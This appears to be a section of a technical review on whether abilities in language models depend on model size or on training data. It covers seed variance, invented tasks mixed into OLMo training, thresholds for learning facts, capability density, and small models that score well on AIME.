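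A few studies have trained several larger models from scratch, but without following them across a threshold. In a 2025 paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the starting weights differed. However, large variation doesn't imply that the results form two clusters, and one model size can't show how the odds change with size.

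Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. After 210 billion tokens, the models averaged 25.9 percent on MMLU, and the standard deviation was so small that none could have been more than about 1.5 points from the average, so all ten were still close to guessing. The study also trained a single 13-billion-parameter model, which improved suddenly at about 800 billion tokens. The ten smaller runs therefore stopped long before their results might have split, and only the one larger run went past that point.

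Studies still commonly train only one model per configuration. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), which includes models with 3 billion parameters, does this for its main experiments because of the cost. In a check with three seeds, the average score of the baseline models hardly changed, but the estimated effect of the new method on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

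The GPT-3 addition results have the same weakness, since they come from one model at each size. With a different seed, the 6.7-billion-parameter model might have learned three-digit addition, or the 13-billion-parameter model might have done no better than the smaller ones.

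## Does changing the data let a small model learn the task?

A model that fails at a task can sometimes learn it, without getting larger, when its training data contains more or better examples. Its size then can't have been the only obstacle. Researchers have tested this by adding invented tasks and facts to a language model's training text at controlled frequencies. Released models provide a rougher test because developers have changed their data, architectures and training methods together.

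### Two invented tasks in general text

Huang and colleagues extended their account of crowding out from linear networks to OLMo, an open family of language models. They trained models at five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of general text. The models differed mainly in width, since all had 16 layers except the smallest, which had 8.

Most familiar tasks occur in text in so many forms that their frequency is hard to measure, so the researchers invented two tasks that the text was very unlikely to contain. They picked 100 random tokens and gave each a number from 0 to 99, which they kept hidden from the models. Each example consists of two of these tokens and an answer.

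- In the comparison task, the answer is one of two arbitrary words that stand for true and false. "Address analyze pony" means that the number for "address" is smaller than the number for "analyze".
- In modular addition, the answer is the token whose number equals the last two digits of the sum.

Each task has 10,000 possible examples. The models were trained on half and tested on the other half, so memorizing the training examples wasn't enough.

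Models of all these sizes had enough parameters to store what either task requires. A full table of answers to the addition task would take about 33,000 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. The comparison task needs even fewer, since a model only has to store the order of the 100 tokens. The model labeled 4 million has about 7 million parameters, including token embeddings.

The frequency of the examples ranged from 7.8 in a thousand to 2.4 in a hundred million. The comparison runs trained for about 50,000 batches of about 4.2 million tokens each, which gives the following numbers for the lower part of the range.

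| Frequency | Examples per batch | Examples in the whole run | Times each training example appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 in 100,000 | 100 | 5 million | 1,000 |
| 2.4 in a million | 10 | 500,000 | 100 |
| 2.4 in 10 million | 1 | 50,000 | 10 |
| 2.4 in 100 million | 1 in every 10 batches | 5,000 | 1 |

### Results by size and frequency

With 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, a model's size mostly affected how quickly it learned. Huang and colleagues plotted each model's loss on the comparison task against its loss on general text, and all sizes followed roughly the same curve. This agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities.

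With one example per batch, small models at first followed the same curve as large ones, then stopped improving at the comparison task, each size at a different loss. When two models had the same loss on general text, the larger one did better at comparison. It had probably seen fewer comparison examples by then, because large models reach a given loss after fewer batches. Larger models also did better for the same amount of computation.

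The theory of feature utility doesn't predict this gap by itself. The gap fits Huang and colleagues' other claim, that small models forget a rare task between examples. It also fits Edelman and colleagues' explanation that wide networks need fewer examples because more of their neurons start with useful connections.

Modular addition was harder. Only the larger models solved new problems, and only when examples were frequent. They did so by grokking, meaning they first memorized the training examples and much later learned the rule behind them. The smallest models didn't grok even at the highest frequencies, with roughly 1,000 examples per batch. But Song and Ye's transformers learned division with a modulus of 113 with fewer than 55,000 parameters when they had nothing else to learn, so the failure may not reflect a minimum size for this kind of task. The small OLMo models may have needed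 a still larger share of addition examples, or a better training method.

The models that succeeded at comparison had learned the order of the tokens, not just a list of pairs. Huang and colleagues found a single direction in the first layer along which the 100 tokens were ordered by number. When they replaced one token's position along this direction with another's, the model's answer matched the new position 96 percent of the time. The ordering was clearer in larger models and in models trained on more examples.

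### The same examples, further apart

The researchers then kept the total number of comparison examples fixed and changed only their spacing. One run had one example in every batch, another had 10 in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth. Small gaps made almost no difference, but larger ones left the model with a higher loss on the task. With 100 examples in every hundredth batch, larger models retained more of what they learned from each burst.

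Another possible reason, besides forgetting, is that a burst teaches the model less to begin with. A burst of 100 examples produces a single weight update, while 100 separate examples contribute to 100 updates, and the usual training methods for language models limit how far one update can move each weight. In either case, a developer with a fixed supply of rare examples would do better to spread them evenly.

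### What the gradients show

Huang and colleagues looked for interference directly by comparing the direction of weight updates in models with 20 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. They first calculated the update that would most improve the comparison task, using all 10,000 examples and the first-layer neurons most involved in the task. They then used cosine similarity to measure how closely each batch's gradient matched that update. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

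| Model | Whole batch, when it contains comparison examples | Ordinary text only |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | fluctuates widely | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 300 million | 0.04 ± 0.04 | close to 0 |
| 1 billion | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

In the 1-billion-parameter model, batches with comparison examples consistently pushed the neurons towards the solution, while ordinary text barely moved them that way. In the 20-million-parameter model, ordinary text moved these neurons about as strongly as comparison examples did in the larger model.

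These figures support the interference account less directly than they seem to. The average for the smallest model is positive, so ordinary text on average pushed it towards the solution, and any harm must come from fluctuations around that average. Some of the difference in fluctuations also arises because random directions overlap less when there are more dimensions. A neuron in the largest model has about 11 times as many input weights as one in the smallest. If each measurement used the same number of neurons, random overlaps would be about a third as large in the largest model, which would account for most of the drop from 0.09 to 0.02.

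Less overlap would still be an advantage of width, but in Huang and colleagues' theory, width helps because the gradients from common tasks become weak once a large model has learned them. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of gradients, not their strength, so it can't confirm that part of the theory.

The experiments cover only two tasks, each with three-token examples, and neither resembles a long chain of reasoning. Huang and colleagues note that they did not test heavily overtrained models. This limitation applies mainly to the larger models, because training on 210 billion tokens gives the smallest model about 30,000 tokens per parameter but the largest only 45.

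They suggest that increasing the frequency of a task in the training data may teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones* presents this as a practical alternative to ever-larger models. It should work best for a few chosen tasks, since giving one task a larger share of the data leaves less for everything else.

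### How much size a higher frequency replaces

Gu and colleagues measured this trade-off for facts, using imaginary biographies. Besides the critical model size, they found a critical mixing ratio for each size. A 410-million-parameter model trained with 1.28 million biographies learned almost none of them when biographies made up 30 percent of the data or less, but got 80 percent of the facts right when they made up 40 percent. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed similar jumps. The jumps also appeared in the loss, so a strict accuracy metric didn't create them.

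Their knapsack argument covers both thresholds and also gives a condition for a single fact. If the loss on web text falls with capacity $M$ as $A M^{-\alpha}$, a model should learn a fact that comes up with frequency $f$ in the training mixture only if

$f > \dfrac{\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}}$

Gu and colleagues tested the formula with 10,000 biographies, split into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies and together made up 1 percent of the data. For each model size, they found the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80 percent. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The formula, with $\alpha$ fitted to the web text, predicted an exponent of 1.283. By the measured exponent, making a fact ten times as common reduces the model size needed to learn it by a factor of about 7, compared with 6 by the predicted exponent.

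The Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families showed a related pattern, in which larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects. The measure of popularity was Wikipedia page views, which are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text. The slope of the relationship between model size and popularity differed between families.

### Learning more from fewer biographies

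If learning depends on how often each fact appears, removing some facts should help the model learn the rest. Gu and colleagues deleted a random part of the 1.28 million biographies and repeated the others more often. They kept the biographies' share of the mixture low enough that the 410-million-parameter model's general performance hardly suffered.

| Biographies kept | Accuracy over all biographies | Implied accuracy on those kept |
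|---|---|---|
| 100% | near 0% | near 0% |
| 62.5% | near 0% | near 0% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% | 71% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 25% | 23.5% | 94% |

The model learned far more after the researchers removed almost half the material. Its parameter count stayed the same, so the near-zero scores did not mean that it lacked the capacity to store biographies, though a researcher who stopped at 62.5 percent could easily have concluded that.

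Shorter wording has the same effect. In another experiment, the researchers continued training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on general text mixed with real Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people. They added short entries that listed only a person's name, birth date and occupation, and kept the biographies' share of the mix at 10 percent. When the entries amounted to a tenth of the original biographies' length, each fact appeared about twice as often, and the model learned four times as many facts. When they amounted to 30 percent of that length, each fact appeared about three times as often, and the model learned twenty times as many.

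Near the threshold, then, modest changes in the data can have a very large effect. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect in Qwen2.5, where a larger share of test questions raised a small model's failed runs to the level of its other runs. But the experiments with biographies also fit the view that capacity is limited, since dropping some facts from the training data let the model learn the others.

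### The falling size for a given score

The size that released models need for a given benchmark score has fallen quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this by capability density:

$\rho = N_{\text{ref}}(S) / N$

Here $N$ is a model's size, $S$ is its score, and $N_{\text{ref}}(S)$ is the size a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would need for the same score. A 2-billion-parameter model that scores the same as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

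The researchers trained reference models of 5 million to 800 million parameters to find how loss depends on size. These models didn't score above chance on most of the tests, so the researchers used stronger released models to find how scores depend on loss. The sizes they give for reference models with good scores are therefore extrapolations.

On five tests covering general knowledge, logical reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density among 29 open models released since 2023 doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, about four months after Mistral 7B was released, MiniCPM matched or beat it with 2.4 billion parameters.

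A trend this steep has to slow down eventually. The size needed for a given score halves every 3.3 months, or falls about twelvefold per year. If the trend continued, a model with about 4 million parameters would match Mistral 7B in September 2026, three years after its release. The smallest OLMo models are roughly that size, and they couldn't learn to add two numbers.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* held the hardware fixed instead. Over 24 months, the best score of any open model running on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. A 14-gigabyte version of Gemma 4 scores 31, close to the 33 of a 110-gigabyte version of GLM-4.6. The two versions store their weights at different precision, so file size is only a rough guide to parameter count.

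### Small models that solve competition problems

Some of the largest claims concern mathematics. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model that cost under $8,000 beat DeepSeek-R1, which has over 400 times as many parameters, on the 2025 AIME. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter successor scored 94.3 percent on the 2026 exam, comparable to the much larger DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Both sets of figures come from the models' own developers.

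*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) compares several small models, with scores averaged over eight attempts.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 35.8% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 49.6% | 35.0% |
| MiniCPM5 | 1 billion | 47.5% | 38.8% |
| Ouro Thinking | 1.4 billion | 50.8% | 44.2% |
| Ouro Thinking | 2.6 billion | 62.5% | 51.7% |
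| Loopie | 6 billion, of which 0.6 billion are active | 80.4% | 70.8% |

Among the models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the best score on the 2025 AIME is nearly twice the lowest. The exam has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. Loopie, the developers' own model, is hard to classify by size because it stores 6 billion parameters but uses only a tenth of them for each token.

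### Other reasons for the high scores

Contamination is one possible reason, since a model may have trained on the test problems. Every model in the table scored 7 to 15 points lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one. The older problems may have leaked into more training data, or the 2025 exam may have been harder. DeepSeek released its distilled model shortly before the 2025 exam, so that model can't have seen the 2025 problems. Its drop of 12 points is typical, so the later models show no clear sign of having benefited from a leak of those problems. But with so few models and problems, a modest effect could easily go unnoticed.

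DeepSeek distilled its small model from the full-size R1 by training it on solutions that R1 had written. The small model's score is good evidence that a model with 1.5 billion parameters can have the ability, but a large model may still have been necessary to produce the training data. Distillation probably doesn't explain the whole trend in density. Xiao and colleagues found that pruned and distilled models usually had a lower density than the originals, though they studied base models, and did so before the small reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 came out.

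Reasoning models also write long solutions before they answer. Chen and colleagues proved that, for chains of functions, written steps can replace layers. These scores are therefore not evidence of a lower minimum size for answering immediately, as GPT-3 had to do in the addition tests.

Developers also train small models for much longer than they used to. Some of the comparison models in *Loop the Loopies!* trained on 25 to 36 trillion tokens, about 100 times as many as GPT-3. Part of the fall in size may therefore come from no longer undertraining small models, rather than from changing the kind of data they see.

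### Rare facts still take parameters

Recalling rare facts still takes nearly as many parameters as it used to. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a preprint by Bojie Li of Pine AI, tests models on about 1,300 questions in seven levels of obscurity, such as when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size.

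Li then used 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to estimate how much models of the same size had improved over time. Accuracy on the rare facts rose by 0.13 points per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If density had doubled every 3.5 months for facts too, the gain would have been about 1.3 points per month. Even at 0.33 points per month, the upper end of the uncertainty range, a model would match one from a year earlier that was less than twice its size.

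In published scores on other tests, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points per month on GPQA Diamond (a set of difficult science questions), 0.8 on MMLU-Pro and 0.6 on MMLU, but only 0.03 on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts. Only ten models had published SimpleQA scores.

Longer outputs helped little with rare facts. Across 30 pairs of models with and without a thinking mode, thinking raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average, and the benefit disappeared for the most obscure questions. In models such as Loopie that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number used per token. A model can therefore do difficult mathematics with few active parameters but still need many parameters in total to store facts.

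The link with size is strong partly because of how Li chose the questions. He dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which favors questions that larger models answer better. Models trained to refuse when unsure also score lower than their knowledge would allow. Neither problem obviously explains why models of the same size improved so much on reasoning tests and so little on rare facts.

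Frequency matters for these facts too. For well-known institutions and places, models gave the right name 73 percent of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47 percent. Texts mention a famous bridge far more often than the year it opened. This fits the threshold frequencies of Gu and colleagues. A developer could teach a small model any particular set of rare facts by repeating them, but has no reason to repeat the obscure ones in Li's test.

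### What a lower threshold says about the size floor

When a small model learns a task, the minimum size needed for that task can be no larger than that model, but only for models that don't have to do more than it does. *VibeThinker-3B* does not claim that its model replaces leading general-purpose models. A small model that specializes in mathematics may succeed because it gives up other abilities, and a general model of the same size might still fail.

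A benchmark score also combines results on many problems. Two models can each solve half of an exam by solving different problems, so the size of the smallest model that reaches 50 percent doesn't establish the minimum size needed for any one problem.

Such successes, however many there are, can't rule out a minimum model size. The slow progress on rare facts is consistent with the limit derived from counting bits, but it doesn't show that current models are close to that limit.
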